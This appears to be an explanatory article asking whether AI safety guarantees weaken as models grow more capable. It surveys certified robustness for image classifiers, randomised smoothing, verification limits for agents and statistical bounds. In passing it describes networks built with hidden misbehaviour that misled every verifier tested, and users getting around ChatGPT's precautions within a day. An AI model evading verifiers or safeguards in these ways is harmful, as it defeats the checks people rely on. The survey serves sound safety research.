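# Do safety guarantees necessarily weaken as AI models grow more capable?

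## What is a safety guarantee, and when has it weakened?

A safety guarantee for an AI model is a statement, backed by a proof or a statistical bound, that a specified property holds for a specified set of inputs under stated assumptions. Aircraft and nuclear power plants have to meet strict, often numerical, safety standards of this sort, but general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, do not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Many people expect this gap to widen as models grow more capable.

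People expect safety guarantees to weaken as models grow more capable because a proof of safety has to cover everything a model does, including behaviour nobody has thought of. A program that sorts letters by postcode does only a few things, so an engineer can check them all, but a model that answers questions, writes software and operates a web browser does vastly more. Yao (2025) makes a strong version of this claim in *The Alignment Trap*: "as AI gets smarter, it becomes exponentially harder to prove it's safe". The word "exponentially" comes from a simple count. If a type of network can produce any pattern of yes and no answers on m inputs, it has 2^m patterns available, about a thousand for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. Yao assumes that m grows with capability.

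But the number of possible behaviours does not determine how hard a proof is. School algebra is enough to prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even, without checking the infinitely many pairs. Also, the 2^m patterns are those a network could have had before training, while a guarantee concerns the single network that training produced. Whether a guarantee weakens as the number of possible behaviours grows depends on what it covers and what counts as weakening.

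### The parts of a guarantee

An early example comes from image classification. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They then proved a limit on how often small changes to the pixels could make the network misread a digit.

| Part of the guarantee | What it settles | The digit classifier |
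|---|---|---|
| Property | What has to hold; its exact statement is the specification | The network names the correct digit |
| Set of inputs | Where it has to hold | Every version of a test image in which no pixel changes by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Assumptions | What the proof takes for granted | The labels on the test images are right, and the computer evaluates the network exactly as the mathematics defines it |
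| Confidence | How likely the procedure is to pass an input wrongly | No chance of error, given the assumptions |
| Method of proof | How anyone knows | A bound on the worst output that any allowed change could cause |

Computing exactly which outputs the altered images can produce is infeasible for all but small networks, so the researchers enclosed those outputs in a larger, simpler region and bounded the worst point in it. If even the worst point gives the right digit, the image has a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size can change the model's answer. If the worst point gives a wrong digit, the image may still be safe, because the region also contains outputs that no altered image produces. The method proved that the error rate was at most 5.82%, while the strongest attack the researchers tried produced an error rate of 4.11%. The images that make up the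 difference were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

Each part can fail the user separately. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of certificates as a security measure, concentrates on the property. Once in use, a model has no access to the true label, so a certificate shows only that the model's label will stay the same, not that it is correct. In the paper's limiting case, a classifier that returns the same class with the same score for everything gets a certificate on every input but is usually wrong. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate.

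A guarantee can cover too narrow a set of inputs. A slight rotation changes many pixels by more than 0.1, and the digit classifier paper itself cites earlier work in which rotations fooled image networks and specially made glasses fooled face recognition. A guarantee's assumptions can also fail, in less visible ways. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which comes to 0 in one common number format with downward rounding, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks in which differences like this trigger hidden misbehaviour, and misled every verifier they tested. All of these failures can occur in a network that only reads digits, so capability does not cause them.

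Capability, or at least generality, affects the specification more directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases guarantees for AI systems on a specification, a verifier and a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The digit classifier barely needs a world model, but a chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed one, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it. The paper says that specifications become harder to write as systems work in more general and open-ended settings.

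### Certificates, statistical bounds and test results

The digit classifier's certificate is deterministic. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a deterministic verifier as one that never passes an input on which an attack exists. A probabilistic verifier may pass such an input, but with probability at most α, a small number the user picks in advance.

The main probabilistic certificate is randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains a tight guarantee. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. An alteration too small to stand out from the noise cannot shift the vote by much. The certified radius, meaning the largest alteration that the certificate covers, is

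$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the noise level, p_A is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64 in straight-line distance between images.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly, so the bounds come from sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a procedure in which one batch of noisy copies determines the winning class and a second batch of n copies gives the lower bound on p_A. If α is 0.001 and the classifier assigns every copy in the second batch to the winning class, a batch of 100 supports a radius of about 1.5σ and a batch of 100,000 supports about 3.8σ. The classifier is the same in both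 cases, so the stronger guarantee comes entirely from more computation.

Some statistical bounds come from tests alone, with no analysis of the model. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. This is slightly optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. An upper bound with 95% confidence would be about three failures per million miles. The bound also holds only while conditions stay as they were in the test, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

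Measured resistance to attack is not a guarantee. Testers attack a model and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which they get the behaviour that a safeguard should prevent. That rate describes only the attackers who took part, at the time of the test. It sets no upper limit on how often others will succeed, because someone with a better method is not a random draw from the same pool. According to Li and colleagues, attacks overestimate robustness and proofs underestimate it. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but Dalrymple and colleagues report that users found ways around its precautions within a day. They rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

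Test results are still evidence, and sometimes good evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on what regulators now ask of AI testing, argues that good behaviour in tests cannot establish a claim of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. But it also says that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, specified properties of moderate consequence.

### Five senses of "weaken"

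A guarantee weakens most plainly when the certified quantity gets worse, as when a newer model has a smaller certified radius or a higher proved upper bound on its errors. This is easy to check in published results. On the digit task, certified accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly and certified) has instead risen, from 94.18% in 2017 to 98.38% in *CTBENCH* (2024).

A guarantee can also weaken relative to capability, when the certified quantity rises more slowly than capability does. This is hard to measure because the two have no common unit. A rise from 90% to 99% can be counted as a gain of nine points or as a tenfold cut in errors, and whether the guarantee lags behind capability can depend on which scale is used.

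A guarantee may also weaken by covering a smaller share of what the model does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a relevant example when discussing how to turn what a model has learned into formally verified code. A physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. If a model gains more skills that are hard to write down in this way, the verified share of its abilities shrinks, even though every existing proof still holds.

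A guarantee may simply take more resources to obtain. Training the provable digit classifier took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues write that methods which carry bounds through every layer need time and memory that grow with the model's size. But AI coding agents may make formal verification cheaper and extend it to infrastructure for which it used to be infeasible, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

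In the last sense, the guarantee stays the same but the required standard rises with the stakes, so a guarantee that was good enough no longer is. Yao has a theorem to this effect, which assumes that tolerance for risk shrinks as capability grows.

The same model's guarantee can weaken in one of these senses and strengthen in another. For example, a hypothetical retailer lets a model approve refunds and can bear an expected loss of $200 a day from wrong approvals. It replaces the model with a better one, then lets the new model approve more and larger refunds.

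| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed ceiling on wrong approvals | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Refunds per day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of a wrong approval | $100 | $1,000 |
| Highest expected loss per day | $100 | $10,000 |
| Ceiling that the retailer needs | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 |

The certified quantity has improved tenfold, but the old guarantee was twice as strict as the retailer needed and the new one is fifty times too weak. If the retailer had given the newer model only the old workload, the highest expected loss would have dropped to $10 a day. The guarantee became inadequate because the retailer chose to give the model a larger workload, which its greater capability made tempting.

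### Three readings of "necessarily"

Read strictly, the claim that guarantees necessarily weaken covers every possible method, including ones nobody has invented. Only a theorem could prove it, and a single method whose guarantees do not weaken as models improve would refute it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a theorem of roughly the kind needed. It concerns agents, meaning language models that can run programs on a computer, and it counts an agent as unsafe if it ever asks to run a dangerous program. The proof uses an agent that runs some program p and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous one. This agent is safe only if p never finishes, and no general procedure can decide that for every program. Strict limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but answering it can take a great deal of computation. If the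 agent's memory has L slots, each holding a number from 0 to B, a verifier that can only query the agent's choices must in the worst case examine (B+1)^L + L − 1 different states of that memory. For twenty slots holding 0 or 1, that is 1,048,595 states, and each extra slot roughly doubles the number.

The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all agents, but particular agents can still be proved safe. Franco and Gershenson describe one that is safe on every input because it only requests a harmless program. The argument also doesn't depend on capability. The theorem applies even to an agent that follows a two-step script, because the difficulty comes from the tools and memory around the agent, and it applies equally to a stronger model with the same tools.

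A weaker version of the claim applies only to today's methods. In 2020, Li and colleagues described such a trade-off: exact verification did not scale to networks of common size, and the approximate methods that did were typically too loose. We can't tell from this pattern alone whether the trade-off is fundamental or a limit of current methods. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not be in fundamental conflict.

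On the weakest reading, guarantees decline unless someone works to maintain them. In the digit task, an ordinarily trained network misread 1.07% of unaltered images, compared with 1.80% for the provable network, but the same proof method gave it an error ceiling of 100%, which is no guarantee. The provable network had a guarantee because its makers trained it to have one. Better AI may also do some of this work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help propose and criticise specifications and find proofs. If guarantees weaken only in this sense, they weaken through neglect, not necessarily as AI grows more capable.

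### Stand-ins for capability

Capability has no single measure, so studies use proxies. One is the number of parameters, which are the values in a network that training adjusts. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of them. Another is training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. A third is benchmark scores, which measure how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks.

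None of these tracks capability exactly. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model without increasing its training compute, by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which may undermine rules based on training compute thresholds. Compute is a much poorer guide to safety than to capability, yet regulators and developers also use such thresholds as stand-ins for acceptable safety, a practice that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes as often incomplete or dependent on context.

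Safety training follows a model's initial training and teaches it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend. It often changes at the same time as capability, though it is not a proxy for capability, and several companies added safeguards to the new models they released in 2025. When a newer model resists attack better or worse than its predecessor, its size and its safety training have usually both changed, so comparing the two models is not enough to tell which change made the difference.

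## Do certificates for image classifiers weaken as the networks grow?

Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers have trained networks of a single design at several sizes and computed certificates for each. The certificates protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against alterations of size 0.5, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

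Researchers have extended two kinds of certificate to networks large enough to classify photographs. One limits how fast a network's score can change as the image changes. The other takes a vote among the network's classifications of noisy copies of the image.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

Take a network that sorts images into two classes by computing a score f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Its Lipschitz constant K is an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of change in the image:

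$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

An alteration can change the answer only if it moves the score from f(x) to zero. To do that, its size must be at least |f(x)|/K, so this is the certified radius. If the score is 3 and K is 2, no alteration smaller than 1.5 can change the answer.

With more than two classes, the radius depends on the margin, the top score's lead over the runner-up. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius as the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the constant for the whole list of scores. The √2 appears because an alteration can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. A network with a constant of 1 needs a margin of about 1.41 for a certificate at radius 1.

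Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Researchers instead work out a constant for each layer and multiply these constants. The product is a valid upper limit, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Together the layers leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer's own constant is 2, which makes the product 4.

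The error compounds with depth. If every layer has a constant of 1.1, the product is about 21 for 32 layers and about 199,000 for 128 layers. With 128 layers, even a score of 100 would give a radius of only 0.0005. This certificate therefore weakens as an ordinary network gets deeper, and it soon becomes useless.

Orthogonal layers avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each layer's constant is exactly 1, so the product of any number of them is also 1. But this restricts what the network can learn. Chiron and colleagues explain that a network with a low constant cannot change its scores sharply, so it cannot be confident on both sides of a narrow boundary between classes. A low constant favours certified accuracy over clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Dividing all the scores by some number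 doesn't help, because the margin and the constant shrink by the same factor, so the radius stays the same.

### Networks with up to two billion parameters

Most networks of this kind used to have at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to 2 billion in *LipNeXt*. They left out attention, the mechanism by which large language models relate different parts of their input, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. Their network instead shifts some of its internal values one position sideways, which mixes information from neighbouring parts of an image without amplifying differences between inputs. They also found a way to keep the layers orthogonal throughout training that takes little computation. The Lipschitz constant is 1 at every size, so the bound cannot loosen as the network grows, and any change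 in the certificates comes from the margins that training achieves.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They kept the depth at 32 layers and varied the width, the number of values each layer handles at each position in the image. The certificates are for radius 1, and the last two columns are computed from their results.

| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points | Certified as a share of clean |
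|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 17.6 | 56.5% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 19.0 | 56.3% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 19.6 | 57.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 20.3 | 58.1% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 21.7 | 58.0% |

The widest network has about sixteen times as many parameters as the narrowest. Certified accuracy rose with each increase in width, so the guarantee did not weaken in the plainest sense. Whether it kept up with capability depends on the measure. The gap between clean and certified accuracy widened from 17.6 to 21.7 points, but the certified share of correct answers rose slightly, from 56.5% to 58.0%. The guarantee lagged when measured by failures, because clean errors fell by 19% while the share of images that were misclassified or uncertified fell by only 9%. None of these measures is obviously the right one. Certified accuracy itself, which rose by almost a third,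 would matter most to a user who acts only on certified answers.

Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 16 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 24.7% to 26.9%. Doubling the depth again to 128 layers left it at 26.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.5%. Certified accuracy may have plateaued, but Hu and colleagues report different results for a network of the same depth and width in a separate comparison of five networks with a billion parameters each. There it reached 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy, and they don't explain the difference. With those figures, certified accuracy would still be rising at 128 layers. The five networks in that comparison ranked in the same order on clean and certified accuracy, with the 32-layer network highest on both.

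Hu and colleagues also trained on all 1,000 classes, with separate networks for each radius. At radius 1, going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters raised clean accuracy from 40.2% to 41.0% and certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4%, so the gap between the two narrowed. At the much smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, clean accuracy rose from 55.9% to 57.0% and certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2%.

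The best earlier result of this kind at radius 1 was 14.2%, from a network with 51 million parameters. At the smaller radius, the benefit of size is less impressive. An earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% using computer-generated training images, and a network 23 times as large, trained without such images, scored only half a point higher. Training remained practical. One pass through the training images took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter network, compared with 10.5 minutes for the earlier one with 86 million.

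These networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used an ordinary classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, more than twice the clean accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter network trained for radius 1. So such certificates can improve steadily while the most capable classifiers don't have them.

### When the larger network lost certified accuracy

Hu and colleagues found in one experiment that a larger network had weaker certificates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

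| Parameters and training data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million, original images | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million, original images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, generated images added | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, generated images added | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

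With only the original images, quadrupling the number of parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points. Researchers call this robust overfitting, where the network gets better at keeping wide margins on its training images but not on new ones. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the small dataset. After they added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, doubling the network's size raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

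The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, spread over a hundred classes instead of ten, and the larger network still had higher certified accuracy on it at every radius, though by only 0.4 points at the largest. Hu and colleagues also give no result for the 64-million-parameter network with generated images, so the original comparison cannot be repeated with more data. Still, the loss appeared in one dataset out of four, and training the same 256-million-parameter network on more data raised its certified accuracy at the largest radius by 11.6 points. The certificates probably got worse here because the network grew without enough data, not because of size alone.

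The choice of training method can matter more than size. Among networks trained without generated images, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 was 49.0%. It came from an older network with 136 million parameters and only 71.6% clean accuracy, which had been trained to sacrifice clean accuracy for certificates at large radii.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no limit on how fast the network's own score changes. A small change to the image barely changes the vote, because most noisy copies of the original could just as well be noisy copies of the altered image.

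The worst case determines the radius. Suppose that the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes, and an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The vote falls fastest if the network's boundary between classes is flat and lies at right angles to the attacker's move. The share is then still

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is again the noise level and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The general formula for the radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), gives the same answer when the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, so that p_B = 1 − p_A.

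With σ = 0.5, raising the share from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. The formula has no term for the size or structure of the network. Jeong and Shin (2023) observe in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that the radius is essentially a function of how accurately the network classifies noisy copies of the image. A network that gets better at this therefore gets a larger certified radius, and so a stronger guarantee, without a new proof.

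However, the number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. If the true share were p, all n copies would vote the same way with probability pⁿ. So even after a unanimous vote, we can conclude only that the share is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius, even for a perfect classifier, is about 1.60 for 10,000 copies, 1.91 for 100,000 and 2.17 for a million.

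The ceiling can make a certificate seem to collapse. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) used up to 100,000 copies per image in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. With noise at 0.25, one of their networks had a certified accuracy of 63.0% at radius 0.5 and exactly 0% at radius 1. The drop to 0% came from the ceiling, which is about 0.95 at that noise level, and not from a fault in the network.

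More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but also makes the images harder to recognise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* describes the noise level, σ, as controlling this trade-off. In a CIFAR-10 example from *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80 as the noise increased. But the average over all images, counting misclassified ones as zero, rose to about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

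Jeong and Shin eased the trade-off by using several noise levels in turn. Their system starts with the most noise and accepts the answer only if the vote is clear enough. Otherwise, it tries again with less noise. In one case, this change and a retrained denoiser raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

### Better components, better certificates

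The history of smoothing on ImageNet shows how more capable components can help. In 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reported a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, using a classifier trained on noisy images. In 2020, other researchers tried to avoid this special training by cleaning each noisy copy of an image with a denoiser and passing it to an ordinary classifier, but they reached only 33%. A 2021 attempt that used an early diffusion model as the denoiser reached 41%.

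Carlini and colleagues repeated the idea in 2022 with better components and reached 71.1% certified accuracy. They used an off-the-shelf diffusion model with 552 million parameters and an off-the-shelf classifier with 305 million, and retrained neither. They write that the method "requires no new technical ideas". They think the 2021 attempt probably fell short because diffusion models weren't good enough then. The proof was the same as in 2019, so the improvement came from models that other people had built for other purposes.

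The classifier seems to matter as well as the denoiser. When Lei and colleagues reran the method with a smaller classifier of about 90 million parameters and 81.35% ordinary accuracy, they certified 61.0% of images at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1, compared with 71.1% and 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues. The two teams tested different samples of images, and their classifiers differed in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The method also did poorly at large radii. At radius 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1%, while a classifier trained specially for noise had reached 23.4%.

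Lei and colleagues provide a better test of the effect of size. Their own method trains a single network to recognise noisy images directly, and they built versions with 90 million and 177 million parameters. The following results use noise of 0.5 in both training and testing.

| Radius | 90 million parameters | 177 million parameters | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 67.2% | 68.2% | +1.0 |
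| 0.5 | 56.6% | 59.2% | +2.6 |
| 1.0 | 45.6% | 51.2% | +5.6 |
| 1.5 | 34.6% | 40.0% | +5.4 |

Here certified accuracy rose more than clean accuracy, and at radius 1 the gap between them shrank from 21.6 to 17.0 points. The gap grew when Hu and colleagues widened their networks. Not all of Lei and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. With noise of 1.0, clean accuracy rose by 4.0 points and certified accuracy by between 2.4 and 4.8, depending on the radius. They tested on 500 images, so one point is five images and the smaller differences could be chance. But at both noise levels the larger network did better at every radius within the ceiling.

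Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report even higher figures of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at radius 1 and 29% at radius 3. A denoiser sometimes misjudges the noise and produces an image unlike any that the classifier saw in training. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that caused the worst such errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Their classifier had only 87 million parameters. The method of Carlini and colleagues, rerun with the same classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, certified 68%, 59% and 22% at those radii. So a change in training raised the certificates without an increase in size. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from just 100 test images, which gives the 74% result a margin of error of almost nine points either way.

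At radius 1, these smoothing results are far above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached with 2 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can wrongly certify an image, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, and consider this unacceptable where security is critical. They add that lowering the probability takes many more noisy copies. For unanimous votes, however, lowering the limit α on that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies n needed for the same radius, because the bound is α^(1/n). If n stays at 100,000, the largest radius that can be certified drops from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

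### The cost per image

Their other objection, to the amount of computation smoothing needs, is harder to answer. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network, while smoothing takes thousands. Lei and colleagues' smaller network took 53 seconds per image to process 100,000 copies on one graphics card, and the larger one took 1 minute 41 seconds. An older method that cleaned each copy in several steps took 52 minutes per image with a tenth as many copies. Each run takes more computation as networks grow, so the computation needed for a smoothing certificate grows roughly in proportion.

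Better methods offset some of this. With 10,000 copies, Lei and colleagues' smaller network needed 6 seconds, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell by only 0.4 points. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a simplified version of the network. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method had higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and was almost ten times as fast.

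Another way to save computation is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a quick check on a single noisy copy of the image. The method first tunes the check on a sample of typical images so that, on average, at most 5% of future images pass it even though an alteration has changed the classifier's answer. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs each. The quick check approved 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of which were used only to choose the label.

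Under this scheme, approval no longer proves anything about an individual image. The 5% limit is an average over all images, so one class of images could far exceed it. Zargarbashi and colleagues intend the method for larger networks, including language models, for which thousands of runs per input would be too slow. If users of large models adopt such checks to save money, their guarantees will be weaker than those for small models, even though the stronger proof would still be valid.

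### How small the certified alterations are

All these radii are small. A typical ImageNet input is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. An alteration of size 1, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.0026, or about two thirds of one of the 256 brightness levels that screens usually show for each colour. At radius 3, the largest in these experiments, the change is about two levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white is an alteration of size 1.73, which is outside a certificate of radius 1.

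Cullen and colleagues point out in *Position* that certificates are often too small to rule out alterations that nobody would notice. They also prove that a certificate for one way of measuring distance can miss attacks that are small by another measure. For example, changing every colour value in an ImageNet image by a single level is an invisible alteration, but its size is 1.52, so a certificate of radius 1 doesn't cover it.

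Larger networks have so far raised the share of images certified at a given radius, but the radii are still small in everyday terms. In their 2025 experiments, Lei and colleagues tested no radius larger than those Carlini and colleagues used in 2022, and a certificate at any of these radii doesn't cover most of the ways a photograph can change.

### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide more "security theater than actual security". They conclude that only a missing certificate gives a user reliable information, because wrong answers and altered images can have certificates too.

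Certified wrong answers are common in practice. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, standard smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified. About one in five certified answers was therefore wrong, even without an attack.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that certificates could help attackers, because seeing where adversarial examples cannot be narrows the search for them. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that a company that believes its model is guaranteed may neglect other protections. They compare certificates to privacy guarantees, which could become mere advertising if developers are not open about how the guarantees work. But they give no evidence about how users of certified classifiers behave.

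They accept that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't make it complete, but think the word "guarantee" will mislead people into relying on certificates too much. They also consider the reply that certificates are currently meant for specialists, and answer that specialists need clear statements of the limits too, and that managers without technical training may read too much into the results.

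A certificate on an altered image is more useful than this critique suggests, provided that the attacker can't move the image more than some distance r. In the standard procedure, which Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, the user computes the certificate for the image as received and accepts the network's answer only if it is certified at radius r. Since the original image must lie within r of the received one, the network would have given it the same answer. The user therefore knows that any alteration made no difference to the answer, even without knowing whether there was one. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer is safe under this assumption, but object that real attackers need not respect the limit and that the answer may have been wrong to begin with.

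The procedure also needs a larger radius than the published figures may suggest. An alteration of size r can reduce an image's certified radius by up to r, so the original needs a radius of at least 2r for its altered version to pass the check. With noise of 0.5, Lei and colleagues' larger network is correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 59.2% of the test images, so an attacker limited to alterations of that size cannot change those answers. But the user is sure to get a certified answer only for the 51.2% that are correct and certified at radius 1. For the other 8%, the attacker may be able to make the system withhold its answer.

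None of these criticisms depends on the size of the network. Greater accuracy reduces one of the problems, since a more accurate network has fewer wrong answers to certify. But it won't extend a distance-based certificate to a rotated photograph, or to an attack that changes the image by more than the certified distance.

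## Does theory require accuracy and robustness to conflict?

Certified accuracy rose with size in most of these experiments, but experiments cannot show that the trend will continue. If a theorem showed that very accurate classifiers must be easy to fool, guarantees would have to weaken once classifiers became accurate enough. Early measurements suggested that more accurate classifiers were easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and reported that smaller alterations to an image fooled the more accurate ones. On one curve fitted to the results, the alteration needed to fool a classifier shrank by about two thirds as accuracy rose from 60% to 80%.

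### A task where accuracy costs robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple task in which accuracy and robustness must conflict. Each input has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input's first feature equals the label 95% of the time. The input also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

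Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This is too little to disguise the first feature, which is always 1 or −1, but it is enough to move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of that average is then wrong 99.87% of the time.

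A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better, it has to overrule the first feature when the weak features disagree, and the attacker can exploit this. An attacked input with the label +1 usually has a first feature of +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. An unaltered input with the label −1 looks the same if its first feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of inputs. A classifier that is 99% accurate must classify at least four fifths of that 5% correctly, so it must misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. Its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right under the worst allowed alteration, is then at most 95% × 1/5, or 19%.

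In general, a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ.

| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The theorem covers every classifier, so neither a larger model nor unlimited training data would help. In this task, a guarantee necessarily weakens as accuracy rises above 95%.

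Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar on real images. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, raised accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training images but lowered it when there were many. One objection is that people recognise images accurately without being fooled by tiny alterations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

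### Real image classes are far apart

The theorem applies to real images only if they resemble the constructed task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this by measuring how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual test attack changes each value by at most 0.031. The gap was smallest relative to the attack in a collection of photographed house numbers, where the distance was 0.094 and the attack limit was 0.031, after excluding three duplicate or very noisy images.

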